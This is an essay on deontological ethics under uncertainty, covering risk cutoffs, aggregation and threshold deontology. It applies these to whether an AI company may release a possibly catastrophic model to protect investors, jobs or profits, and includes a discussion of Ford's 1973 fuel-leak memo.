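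The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells an example in which two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches that will each kill ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier responsible. An absolutist thinks it is permissible to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but never an innocent one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 3% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one then has a 3% risk of killing an innocent person. Shooting both has a 5.9% risk, because the chance that both are guilty is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1%. If the absolutist's cutoff for acceptable risk is between 3% and 5.9%, it seems that the absolutist may shoot each skier but not both.

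### How small risks add up

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that a cutoff conflicts with a very plausible principle. If one act is right whether or not a person does a second, and the second is right whether or not they do the first, then it should be right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases such as a bomb with two wires, where cutting either one alone is safe but cutting both sets it off. The principle applies to the skiers because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

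If each act has an independent chance p of killing an innocent person, the chance that at least one of n acts does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3%, that chance exceeds 50% after 23 acts.

| Number of acts | Chance that at least one kills an innocent person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 50 | 78% |

An absolutist could apply the cutoff to the whole series, so that shooting the first skier makes it wrong to shoot the second. Huemer replies that this would require abolishing criminal courts. Suppose courts were far more cautious than any real court and convicted only when the chance of innocence was below one in 20,000, a thousandth of the cutoff. A million convictions close to that limit would still include about 50 innocent people.

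A reader's comment on *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, a blog version of the argument, defends Anscombe's view that it is always unjust to knowingly punish an innocent person. The comment distinguishes knowing that some convicted people are innocent from knowing that a particular defendant is innocent. This is a fair defence of Anscombe's rule, but it doesn't settle how sure a court has to be before it convicts anyone.

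It is also unclear whose acts belong in the series. If it includes everyone's acts, each jury would need stronger evidence than the last, because earlier juries had used up some of the permitted risk. If each jury counts only its own acts, one that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure about its next defendant, while a new jury could convict when 95% sure.

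AI companies would face the same difficulty. Suppose five companies each release four models, and each release has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every release is below the 5% cutoff, but together they carry a 46% chance of catastrophe, so a cutoff for single acts gives the public very little protection from an industry. Applying the cutoff to each company's own series would limit each to one release, since two would carry a 5.9% chance. But twenty companies with one release each would all comply, and the public would still face a 46% risk. A company could also avoid the limit by splitting itself in two. If companies had to count each other's releases, the first to release a model would use up most of the permitted risk, and its rivals would not be allowed to release equally dangerous models.

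### Judging the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that a cutoff can avoid the paradox if constraints rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 3% chance of being shot while innocent. Nobody faces a 5.9% chance, because the two skiers together are not a third person who could object. Courts are permissible for the same reason, as long as each defendant's chance of a wrongful conviction is low enough.

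In Huemer's counterexample, Joe is a soldier in a just war who can end it in several ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. Suppose the person-by-person rule forbids any act with more than a 10% chance of killing a particular innocent person. Joe could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he could have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in those cities faces more than a 10% chance of death, so the rule permits destroying a city but not shooting the brother.

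Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, makes a similar objection with a case much like McCarthy's polluted river. Someone wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but driving will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk of dying from it is only about one in seven billion, yet it is plainly wrong to kill someone for a pair of shoes.

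These cases are hard to answer, and they bear directly on AI. If a model were certain to kill a million people, but no one could predict which ones, each of the world's eight billion people would face a risk of one in 8,000, far below a 5% cutoff. But judging risk person by person doesn't help the companies if their models might kill everyone. A defendant usually faces one trial, whereas every release would endanger the same people, so after twenty releases each of them would have faced a 46% chance of death. Huemer points out that the paradox returns whenever several acts threaten the same person.

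### A cutoff from stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, argues that a cutoff need not be arbitrary, using a way of comparing gambles called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays a dollar if a coin lands heads, and another pays two dollars if it lands tails. The heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket stochastically dominates it. It is hard to see why anyone would prefer the heads ticket, since the tails ticket has the same chance of paying at least a dollar and a greater chance of paying two.

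Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house. If there was a promise, keeping it is the best possible outcome and breaking it is the worst. If there was no promise, the game is more enjoyable than painting. At exactly a 50% chance of a promise, painting offers an even chance of the best outcome or a dull afternoon, while the game offers an even chance of a good afternoon or the worst outcome. Painting dominates because its better outcome beats the game's better outcome and its worse outcome beats the game's worse outcome. At 49% it no longer dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of being at least as good as a good afternoon and painting has only a 49% chance. When it is also uncertain how enjoyable the game will be, the cutoff can be lower, and in one version it is 40%.

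This gives a reason for a particular cutoff, which other defenders of cutoffs have struggled to find. But the cutoff is far too high for killing, since a judge should not sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that dominance does not distinguish here between white lies and grave wrongs, and regards it as a minimum that other principles could make stricter. The simple version also assumes that fulfilling a duty is better than any ordinary good. This is easier to believe about keeping a promise than about holding back a dangerous product, because holding it back seems merely acceptable.

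Tarsney proposes judging each choice in a series separately and treating the series as permissible if each choice is. Someone may then shoot both skiers, even with one bullet, provided they had the option of shooting either one alone. But if the only options are to shoot both with a single bullet or to shoot neither, there is just one choice, and its risk may exceed the cutoff. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. The proposal would also permit an AI company to make any number of releases as long as each release's risk was below the cutoff, which is what people worried about repeated risks want to prevent.

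### Endangering as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to judge how wrong it is to risk killing someone by multiplying the wrongness of killing by the probability of death. Multiplying makes sense if the goal is to produce as much of some value as possible, but many deontologists think constraints are rules about what people intentionally do. For example, lying may be wrong because it is disrespectful, but it doesn't follow that a 10% chance of saying something false is a tenth as disrespectful.

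On this view, killing someone, endangering them and exposing them to a trivial risk are different acts governed by different rules. One rule might permit endangering people only for a very significant good, while another permits trivial risks for small goods. Tenenbaum says he is a poor driver and a terrible shot, and suggests that a passenger might be more likely to die on a drive home with him than if he fired a few shots at them from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering them. This example, like the comparison between a Sunday drive and Russian roulette with a million chambers, suggests that the probability of death is not all that matters.

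Small differences in probability also do not always affect what someone should do. In another of Tenenbaum's cases, a person in a boat can reach only one of two bays, each with three people drowning in it. The chance of arriving in time is 98% for one bay and 97% for the other. Tenenbaum thinks the person may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, even though multiplying lives by probabilities favours the bay with the 98% chance.

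Tenenbaum accepts that each act in a series can be permissible even when the series is not. In one example, someone takes a dog to work, where an unidentified colleague has a serious allergy. The colleague would be in danger only if they got stuck in a lift with the dog, which is very unlikely on any one trip. If it happened, the owner could honestly call it a tragic coincidence. But if the owner becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, they can no longer say that, because the accident was likely to happen eventually. Deciding to bring the dog every day is a further act, which the owner must also justify.

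This is a sensible way to think about a company that plans a long line of increasingly capable models. The company can't defend each release as a small risk while ignoring the policy that release is part of. But Tenenbaum gives no method for working out how many releases are too many, and the argument is harder to apply to twenty companies that release one model each, because none of them decided on all twenty releases.

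### Discounting both sides

Seth Lazar is more willing to use probabilities. His *In dubious battle* rejects a fixed standard for killing modelled on "beyond reasonable doubt" and considers fitting deontology into decision theory, which evaluates an option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If killing one person counts as much as failing to prevent 1,000 deaths, a 1% chance of killing someone counts as much as failing to prevent ten.

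A threshold deontologist can discount both sides in this way. Let p be the chance that an act does harm H, and q the chance that it averts harm B. The multiplicative rule then becomes:

q × B > m × p × H

Suppose m is 1,000 and the bomb will kill 1,000 people. Removing the detonator has a 50% chance of stopping the bomb and a 10% chance of killing the bystander. The expected number of lives saved is 500, which is more than 1,000 × 0.1, or 100, so Janik may try. If removing it were certain to kill the bystander, the expected number of lives saved would have to be more than 1,000, so Janik could not try.

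Under the additive rule, we must also multiply T by p, so that q × B must exceed p × (H + T). Otherwise a drive with a one in a million chance of killing someone would be permissible only if it saved about 1,000 lives.

Huemer recommends this kind of discounting and thinks it lets moderate deontologists escape the paradox about repeated risks. He is right about the multiplicative rule, at least for independent acts, because if two acts each avert, on average, more than 1,000 times the harm they do, then so does the pair. But a moderate deontologist who keeps a separate cutoff for probability has the same problem as an absolutist.

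Tarsney's argument against absolutism also shows why discounting is easier for someone who accepts thresholds. It begins with a person who takes a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten people. If that is permissible, it seems permissible to do it 1,000 times for different people, although the chance of killing at least one of them is then about 99.996%. Doing all this at once, by pressing a single button, should make no difference. Killing exactly ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000 then seems little different. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps. A threshold deontologist only has to decide whether saving 1,000 lives for each life taken is enough, because that ratio is the same throughout.

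However, discounting puts no limit on the total risk. Twenty releases that together carry a 46% chance of catastrophe would be permissible if they offered enough expected benefit. A company also can't simply add up the benefits of each release, because if the twentieth kills everyone, most of what the other nineteen achieved is lost too.

Lazar (2016) recognises that the simple calculation leaves things out. *Anton's Game* uses a repeated choice to raise questions about tiny probabilities, whether earlier costs should affect later decisions, and reasons, independent of any resulting harm, against imposing risks. If playing roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs them even when the chamber is empty, the shooter has to justify more than the expected deaths. Tarsney objects more broadly that weighing everything by probability gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. That seems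 exaggerated if m is 1,000, since the rule still forbids Leona to kill the patient.

### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a well-known problem for anyone who multiplies values by probabilities. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

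The same thing can happen to a constraint. Suppose someone tells Janik that killing a particular bystander has a one in a trillion chance of saving a billion billion future lives. The expected number of lives saved is a million, far more than the 1,000 that would justify the killing. Raising the threshold to ten million wouldn't protect the bystander, because the person could simply claim that more lives were at stake. The threshold was supposed to allow killing only in real emergencies, but it doesn't do that if a tiny chance of saving enough lives can also meet it.

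Some philosophers propose ignoring very small probabilities. Barrington objects that the result can then depend on trivial details. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and they ignore any possibility below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians in it. If Doris's does, it will hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101, and the chance of each is 0.2%. Boris has to take the danger seriously, but Doris ignores both possibilities and fires. An AI company could do the same by listing fifty ways its model might cause a catastrophe and dismissing each as too unlikely to consider.

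Another proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach among others, is to cap the total value of good consequences. If saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points and killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000, no benefit can justify more than a 10% risk of killing. Such a cap suits absolutists better than threshold deontologists, who think that saving enough people can justify a certain killing. Threshold deontologists could set the cap higher, but saving another million people would still add almost no value once the total was near it.

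A threshold deontologist could more naturally require a realistic chance of averting the catastrophe before a benefit can justify infringing a constraint, while still counting every chance of harm. Zamir and Medina's excluders could work like this. This asymmetry makes sense because a constraint protects people from what others do to them, and a remote hope is a poor reason to remove that protection. The requirement can't be very strict, since a 1% chance of saving everyone on Earth might justify killing one person. It also needs its own threshold, which will be as vague as the others. But it would forbid Janik from killing the bystander on the basis of a story that is almost certainly false.

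### When experts disagree about the chance

So far the probabilities have been known. Anyone who understands the revolver agrees that it has a one in six chance of firing. With AI, there are no past extinctions to count, and informed people can reach very different estimates from the same evidence. Suppose three experts put the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 1% and the average is about 7%, so with a cutoff of 5%, whether the release is permissible depends on whether one uses the median or the average.

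How a risky choice turns out cannot settle whether someone should have made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. One drug will safely relieve it. Of two others, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the safe drug, even though she knows one of the others would work better. If she gambled and the patient was cured, she would still deserve blame. So would a company that released a dangerous model, even if it happened to cause no harm.

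The company's own beliefs shouldn't settle the matter either, since it could then make a release permissible by convincing itself that harm was unlikely. It would be better to use the probability that the evidence supports, including evidence the company could reasonably have collected. Tenenbaum gives the example of a host who has to find out whether a guest is vegetarian before serving meat, and can't avoid this duty by not asking. He also describes someone who charges children to pet a llama and knows that it doesn't spit. If the owner learns that llama saliva would leave one child in agony for life, the owner no longer seems to know this well enough to let that child near the llama. The owner has the same evidence about the llama as before, but needs more because the possible harm is greater.

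Even careful use of the evidence may leave a range of reasonable estimates. On one permissive view, an option is acceptable if it does best on at least one of them, which would let a company rely on the 0.1% estimate and disregard the 20% one. A more cautious approach is to require an act that infringes a constraint to be justified on every reasonable estimate. This seems right when the people at risk have not agreed to it, because they would be the ones harmed if the company were mistaken. Someone still has to exclude unreasonable estimates, or one baseless estimate could block a vaccine. A company with money at stake is badly placed to decide which estimates to exclude.

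Disagreement also changes the calculation for repeated risks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pessimists are right and each release has a 6% chance of catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the optimists are right and releases carry no danger. The average risk for the first release is 3%, as before, but the total for twenty is about 35%, not 46%, because no number of releases will do any harm if the optimists are right. Nineteen safe releases would reduce the probability that the pessimists are right to about 24%, and the chance of catastrophe from the twentieth to about 1.4%. That reasoning works only if the twentieth model is like the others, because the safe record of weaker models is poor evidence that a much more capable one will be safe.

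## Can investor losses or lost profits count toward a threshold?

Suppose an AI company has spent $50 billion of its investors' money on a model and then discovers that the model might cause a catastrophe. If it holds the model back, it will go bankrupt. The investors will lose the $50 billion and the $200 billion in profit they had hoped to make. Ten thousand employees will lose their jobs, some pensions will shrink, and hospitals that use the company's older models will need a new supplier.

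The company might want to add all of this to B, the harm it averts by releasing the model, but a threshold deontologist could count some of these losses without counting the others. Only the $50 billion is money people had before losing it; the $200 billion is money they never had. The employees, pensioners and patients would suffer from the failure of a business whose profits were mostly going to other people.

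### Averting harm and conferring benefits

Moore gave more weight to averting horrors than to making people well off, and Keating's account of harm as impairment helps explain why. Blindness or chronic pain interferes with almost anything a person might want to do, so it is bad for nearly everyone. The value of a benefit depends much more on the person's plans. Exceptional hand-eye coordination, for example, matters a great deal to a tennis professional and very little to a law professor. Keating concludes that only something of comparable importance can justify a significant risk of devastating injury.

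This is a good reason to leave out the $200 billion. Someone who ends the year with the same savings they started with has not suffered an impairment, no matter how much they expected to gain.

The line between forgone gains and losses is less clear. Suppose someone buys shares for $10,000, the price rises to $50,000 because traders expect the dangerous model to sell well, and it falls back to $10,000 when the company cancels the release. The $40,000 the shareholder feels they have lost was only the market's estimate of future profits from the model. If those profits don't count toward the threshold, the fall in the share price shouldn't either. Otherwise, a company could turn any hoped-for profit into a loss that counts just by selling shares first.

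Keating also denies that ordinary business losses are harms. He argues that it is usually acceptable to put a competitor out of business but usually wrong to break the competitor's finger, even though most people would prefer the broken finger. He is right, but this shows only that people may normally inflict business losses on each other, not that such losses are minor. A retired couple who lose their savings, and then their home, have lost much of the independence that Keating thinks makes physical safety so important. So the distinction between harms and benefits excludes the $200 billion, but not all of the $50 billion.

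Consequentialists could make a similar distinction. In *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, Slavny (2024) replies that some forms of consequentialism can accommodate at least part of Keating's theory. For instance, a consequentialist might hold that an injury makes the world worse by more than an equally expensive gift makes it better.

### The transmitter room

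In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Electrical equipment has fallen on a worker called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury will not get worse if the station waits. Scanlon asks whether it matters if one million, five million or a hundred million people are watching.

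Most people think the station should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching. Each viewer would miss fifteen minutes of football, which is trivial compared with an hour of agony, and nobody experiences the combined disappointment of a hundred million people. But if small claims could be added together, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there.

Thomson held a strict version of this idea in *The Realm of Rights*. She thought that gains to different people do not add up when they conflict with someone's claim, so at least one person must stand to gain enough on their own to justify infringing it. This would rule out appeals to investors' losses, since no investor's financial loss is worse than another person's death. But it would also forbid Janik from acting, because none of the people between Washington and Boston would lose more than the bystander. Threshold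 deontologists therefore have to let deaths add up, even if they don't let financial losses do so.

Limited aggregation allows this. It lets claims of similar weight add up but prevents small claims from outweighing a much more serious one. Simons describes an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a rescuer can save only one of two people, and saving one of them would also cure a sore throat. Kamm thinks the rescuer should still toss a coin because the sore throat is too trivial to affect who lives.

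Deciding which claims are serious enough to count is harder. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) proposes that a person's claim counts against a stranger's life only if that person would be allowed to meet it instead of saving the stranger. People may save their own legs rather than a stranger's life, but they may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. On this view, no number of headaches could outweigh a death, though enough people losing their legs could.

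If 100 million people held the company's shares through funds and pensions, the $50 billion would cost them an average of $500 each. Nobody may let a stranger drown to save $500, so on Voorhoeve's test these losses count for nothing against a death, whatever they add up to. But some people may have put their life savings into the company. A 70-year-old might be allowed to keep those savings rather than spend them all on saving a stranger, and if so, that claim would count.

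But Voorhoeve's test is about whom to rescue, and the company would be putting people in danger. Nobody may push a stranger under a train to protect their own savings, or even their own legs. A test for endangering people should be stricter than one for failing to save them. Under a stricter test, even the ruined investors' claims would probably not count against a serious risk of death.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross rejects limits on aggregation. As Simons explains, Norcross points out that nobody thinks society must impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, although higher limits kill people and most of the benefit is convenience. He concludes that some number of headaches would justify killing an innocent person.

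The usual reply is that drivers both benefit from the higher limit and bear its risks. Simons doubts that this is enough. He imagines that the station can keep the match on air only by sending a signal that makes one randomly chosen television explode, probably killing a viewer. All billion viewers benefit and share the risk, yet he thinks sending the signal is hardly permissible. That isn't so clear, because each viewer's risk is at most one in a billion, and driving a few miles to watch the match with a friend is more dangerous. But even if sending the signal is permissible, that doesn't help the AI company's investors, who would receive most of the money while the whole public bore the risk.

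### Investors accepted the chance of loss

According to Keating, people accept the possibility of losing when they take up sports, business or love, and markets cannot deliver the benefits of competition if firms cannot fail. Shares in a new company are much riskier than government bonds, so investors buy them only if they expect a higher return for taking the risk. The law already limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, even when the company cannot compensate everyone it has injured. It would be unfair to protect shareholders further by moving part of their risk onto people who get no return for bearing it.

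Accepting a risk doesn't make the loss unimportant. Rescuers still try to save mountaineers who knew that climbing was dangerous. But rescuers may not start an avalanche above a village to free a trapped climber. Because the climber chose the risk, the villagers have a strong reason to object to being endangered for the climber's sake. The public can object in the same way to being endangered to protect investors.

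Some people have money in the company without having chosen to put it there. A teacher's pension fund, for example, may hold the company's shares without the teacher knowing. But the fund probably spreads its money across many companies, so the teacher would lose only a small amount, too little to count under limited aggregation. People who stand to lose nearly everything have usually made a deliberate bet on one company.

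The exceptions are mostly employees. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its shares made up more than half of the assets in its employees' retirement plan. Many of them had trusted management, and it would be harsh to say they had accepted the loss. Their claims should count for something, though the best way to protect people like them is to stop companies from filling retirement plans with their own shares.

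### Profit that depends on danger

Nobody has a claim to profits that can only be made by wrongfully endangering people, just as a burglar cannot complain that giving up burglary would reduce their income. Simons quotes a similar example from the American Law Institute's summary of accident law, in which a motorist races a train to a level crossing. A jury deciding whether the motorist drove carelessly may ignore any pleasure they took in the race, because society need not recognise it as a proper benefit.

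The company could answer that this is circular. The threshold is supposed to determine whether releasing the model is wrong, so we can't assume beforehand that the danger is wrongful. If the stakes are high enough, the release is permissible and the company will have earned its profits honestly.

The company can avoid this circular reasoning by considering the other stakes first. If they justify the release without counting profits, perhaps because of the lives it would save, the company may keep whatever it earns. If they are not enough, the profits cannot make up the difference. Investors are entitled to the profits only if the release is permissible, so that entitlement can't help to justify the release.

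This reasoning applies only to the extra profit that comes from the danger. If a safer version of the model would earn $150 billion, only $50 billion of the expected $200 billion depends on releasing the dangerous one. The reasoning also doesn't apply to the $50 billion that investors put in, which was theirs before the danger existed.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a comparable legal rule. Directors are disloyal to their company if they knowingly cause it to seek profit by breaking the law. Judge Leo Strine stated this rule in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), writing that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The case followed an explosion in April 2010 that killed 29 miners at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Shareholders accused the directors of letting the company put profit ahead of mine safety law, and asked the court to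 block the company's sale. Strine refused to block it.

Delaware law is similar in that a director cannot defend illegal shortcuts by showing that the profit exceeded the fines, however large the profit was.

But the rule protects the company rather than the people the company endangers. Directors owe the duty to the corporation and its shareholders, so the miners' families could not have sued for a breach of it. The rule also depends entirely on what the law forbids. It would cover a company that knowingly broke a law on shop opening hours and harmed no one, but not one that released a catastrophically dangerous model in a country where that was legal. A moral constraint against endangering people applies whether or not the law forbids it.

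### Jobs, pensions and supply

Employees who lose their jobs have a better claim than investors, because most of them weren't going to share much of the profit. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes how the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner would decide a case about a cement factory whose pollution makes local families ill. Closing the factory would prevent illness but could raise the price of cement and put many people out of work. Posner thinks courts should refuse to close it if the health benefits are smaller than the total economic costs.

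American product liability law is stricter. The American Law Institute advises courts deciding whether a product's design is defective to ignore both the effect on corporate earnings and any loss of jobs in the industry, as Simons notes. Ignoring earnings fits the arguments about investors. It may also be sensible for a court to ignore jobs, since it would otherwise have to forecast employment in every lawsuit, but this is too strict as a moral rule because losing a job can damage someone's health as well as their income.

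Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), studied men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs, mostly in the recession of the early 1980s. They estimated that losing such a job at 40 shortened a man's life by one to one and a half years. If all 10,000 of the AI company's employees lost their jobs and were affected as badly, they would lose 10,000 to 15,000 years of life in total. At 40 years per death, that equals 250 to 375 deaths. The true figure would probably be much lower, because software engineers usually find new work more easily than steelworkers did in a recession, but job losses still belong in the calculation.

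The company would also have to show that endangering the public was the only way to prevent these harms, which it usually isn't. A government can support people who lose their jobs and guarantee their pensions. A bankruptcy court can keep a supplier running while it looks for a buyer. Some hospital patients might die if the company's older models suddenly stopped working. Those deaths would count fully toward the threshold, but they would be a reason to keep the older models running, not to release the new one.

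The same is true of investors, because money can make up for their losses. Keating discusses a 1910 case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, in which a ship stayed tied to someone else's dock during a storm and damaged it. The court allowed this but made the ship's owner pay for the damage. Keating thinks comparing costs and benefits was appropriate because the ship and the dock were both replaceable property. If keeping the ship there had killed a dock worker, the owner could not have repaired the harm with money. A government that thought investors' losses were intolerable could compensate them without putting anyone in danger.

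A general economic collapse would be harder to put right. If AI companies had borrowed so much that their failure caused a depression, the harm would reach people all over the world. *Trading off Lives and Livelihoods* gives a recent example of economic and medical harms competing. Covid restrictions saved lives but also did massive harm through lost income, domestic violence, mental illness and suicide.

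The number of deaths from an economic collapse depends greatly on the country and the kind of collapse. Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, after the Soviet economy broke down, although heavy drinking accounts for some of the fall. Ordinary recessions in rich countries seem to be different. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000), Christopher Ruhm found that when unemployment in an American state rose by one percentage point, the death rate fell by about half a per cent. Suicides increased, but deaths from car crashes and heart disease decreased.

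A company that warns of economic collapse should therefore estimate how many people would die or become seriously ill. If the number is large, those deaths and illnesses count towards the threshold, but the fall in share prices shouldn't count in addition to them.

### Trading money for lives

Ordinary safety policy is the best evidence that money can count against lives. *Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices* describes putting a money value on reduced risks as the "linchpin" of deciding whether public health measures are worthwhile.

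The 2021 article contrasts these values with court awards, which depend on what a particular victim has lost. A regulator might value each life at $5 million, estimate how many lives reversing cameras would save, and require the cameras only if the total value of those lives exceeds what the cameras cost. Even people who dislike this method accept its results every day. Simons observes that, because they like the bubbles, people accept the tiny risk that a bottle of fizzy drink will explode and kill someone.

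Money can also save lives. If a government spends $100 million to prevent one death, it may have to give up a vaccination programme that would have prevented fifty. Richer people also tend to live longer, so an expensive regulation can cause deaths by making people poorer. In 1999 three economists, Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi, estimated that every $15 million of regulatory costs leads to about one extra death. At that rate, losing $50 billion would cause about 3,300 deaths. The AI company's investors' losses should cause fewer, partly because of inflation since 1999 and partly because losing money affects wealthy people's health less.

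Zamir and Medina rank lives above any amount of money, which seems to leave little room for such trades. Wonnell describes their ranking as lexical priority, so money would matter only in choosing between options that were equally good at saving lives.

Giving life absolute priority over economic losses is too strong as a rule for every risk. Simons objects that an hour of someone's life need not be worth more than a factory, and that absolute priority is even less plausible when the danger to life is tiny and the other loss is likely. A more modest rule would let money help justify small risks when the people exposed to them also benefit, as with fizzy drinks, but not large risks that one group imposes on another for profit.

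Counting money also gives rich people more influence over the result. Simons recalls that Posner admitted a legal system designed to maximise wealth would let people drive faster in poor neighbourhoods, where victims have less income to lose. Posner later gave up the view that wealth is valuable in itself, and American agencies value lives equally whatever the victims earn. Counting investor losses raises the same problem, because the richest tenth of American households own most of the country's shares.

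American law has a compromise that considers an industry's survival but not its profits. Under what Keating calls the feasibility standard, a company has to keep reducing a serious risk until further reductions would threaten the long-term survival of the activity. A federal appeals court held in a 1980 case about workplace lead that a standard can be feasible even if it threatens the survival of some companies. Keating thinks the feasibility standard makes sense only when the activity is worth more than the safety given up for it, as people assumed about refining petroleum. Applied to AI, the standard might protect the development of useful systems, but it wouldn't protect any particular company or its investors.

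### Ford's 1973 memo

The best-known attempt to weigh money against lives is a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby. American regulators were considering a rule to stop fuel from leaking when a vehicle rolled over. The memo compared the cost of complying with the value of preventing the fires.

| Item | Number | Value or cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
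| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.50 million |

The arithmetic is correct, and the costs are about 2.8 times the benefits. But the conclusion depends on the value assigned to a life. If the other figures stay the same, the change becomes worthwhile once that value reaches about $689,000. The US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million, while $200,000 in 1973 is equivalent to only about $1.5 million today. By current standards, the change would easily have been worth making.

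In the popular version of the story, Ford knew that the fuel tank of its small car, the Pinto, could burst in a rear-end collision, and used the memo to decide that paying for the deaths was cheaper than fixing the tank. Mark Dowie's article *Pinto Madness* (1977), in the magazine Mother Jones, did the most to spread this account.

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the popular account of Ford's Pinto memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo was about rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered all new cars and light trucks in the United States, not just Pintos. Ford prepared it for the safety regulator, which had itself produced the $200,000 figure as an estimate of what a death cost society, not of what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The memo did not guide the Pinto's design, since the car had been on sale since 1970. Schwartz did not clear Ford completely,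 because there was evidence that it had rejected inexpensive improvements to the Pinto's fuel tank partly to save money.

The correction changes the moral question, because investors would not have paid most of the $137.5 million. Ford and its competitors would probably have passed much of the $11 per vehicle on to buyers, who would also have been in many of the vehicles that caught fire.

Keating's distinction counts against the memo's conclusion, since saving $11 is a small benefit and burning to death is among the most serious harms. Limited aggregation seems to count against it too. Nobody may let a stranger burn to save $11, so 12.5 million savings of $11 should not together outweigh 180 deaths. But when the memo was written, nobody knew who would die, and 180 deaths amount to about one for every 69,000 vehicles. A buyer could reasonably ask whether removing that risk was worth $11.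 Many would have said yes, but saying no would not have been obviously absurd. Limited aggregation is hard to apply to cases like this because, before anyone knows who will die, the claim to be spared the risk is small, as is the claim to save $11.

The argument from acceptance depends on who would have paid. Shareholders know that new safety rules can reduce profits, so they could not have complained about their share of the cost. Buyers could have accepted the danger in return for a cheaper car, but only if someone had told them about it. The argument about wrongful profits is that nobody was entitled to the savings if leaving out the change was wrong, so it adds little until we know whether it was.

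Simons describes a rule that gives safety extra weight without ignoring costs. Under it, a company is negligent if a precaution costs less than n times the expected harm it would prevent, where n is more than one. If n is two, the expected harm counts as $99 million and Ford could leave the change out, but if n is three, the harm counts as $149 million and Ford would have to make it. This is a multiplicative threshold with a factor much lower than 1,000.

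Juries often seem to object to the calculation itself. Simons reports an experiment by Viscusi in which mock jurors were more likely to punish companies that had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety measure than companies that had not, even when the analysis supported the company's decision. Schwartz noticed that defence lawyers avoid mentioning such analyses for this reason. But a company that leaves out a safety feature without estimating how many people will die shows those people no more respect than one that makes the estimate. The fair objection is to giving people's lives too low a value, or trading their safety for someone else's money.

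### How much could the money justify?

Suppose the AI company rejects all these reasons for excluding money and counts every dollar. At $10 million a life, the investors' $50 billion loss and $200 billion of forgone profit are equivalent to 25,000 lives. Human extinction would kill eight billion people. Even if releasing the model were certain to save all the money, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would permit a risk of extinction no higher than 25,000 in eight billion, or one in 320,000. A multiplicative threshold of 1,000 would reduce that to one in 320 million.

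| What the company counts | Equivalent lives | Highest risk of extinction if m is 1 | Highest risk of extinction if m is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' losses and forgone profits | 25,000 | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 320 million |
| Investors' losses only | 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| 10,000 lost jobs, at the highest estimate | 375 | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 21 billion |

These limits are generous to the company, because they leave out everyone who would have been born later and all the money investors would lose in an extinction. Even under the rule that favours investors most, a company could not justify releasing a model by pointing to its investors if its staff think there is as little as a 1% chance that the model will kill everyone.

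Whether money counts makes a much bigger difference for smaller disasters. If the worst outcome were a million deaths, the same $250 billion would justify a risk of up to 2.5% under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A company could then expose a million people to a 2.5% chance of death to protect its investors, unless the investors' money was excluded or discounted.

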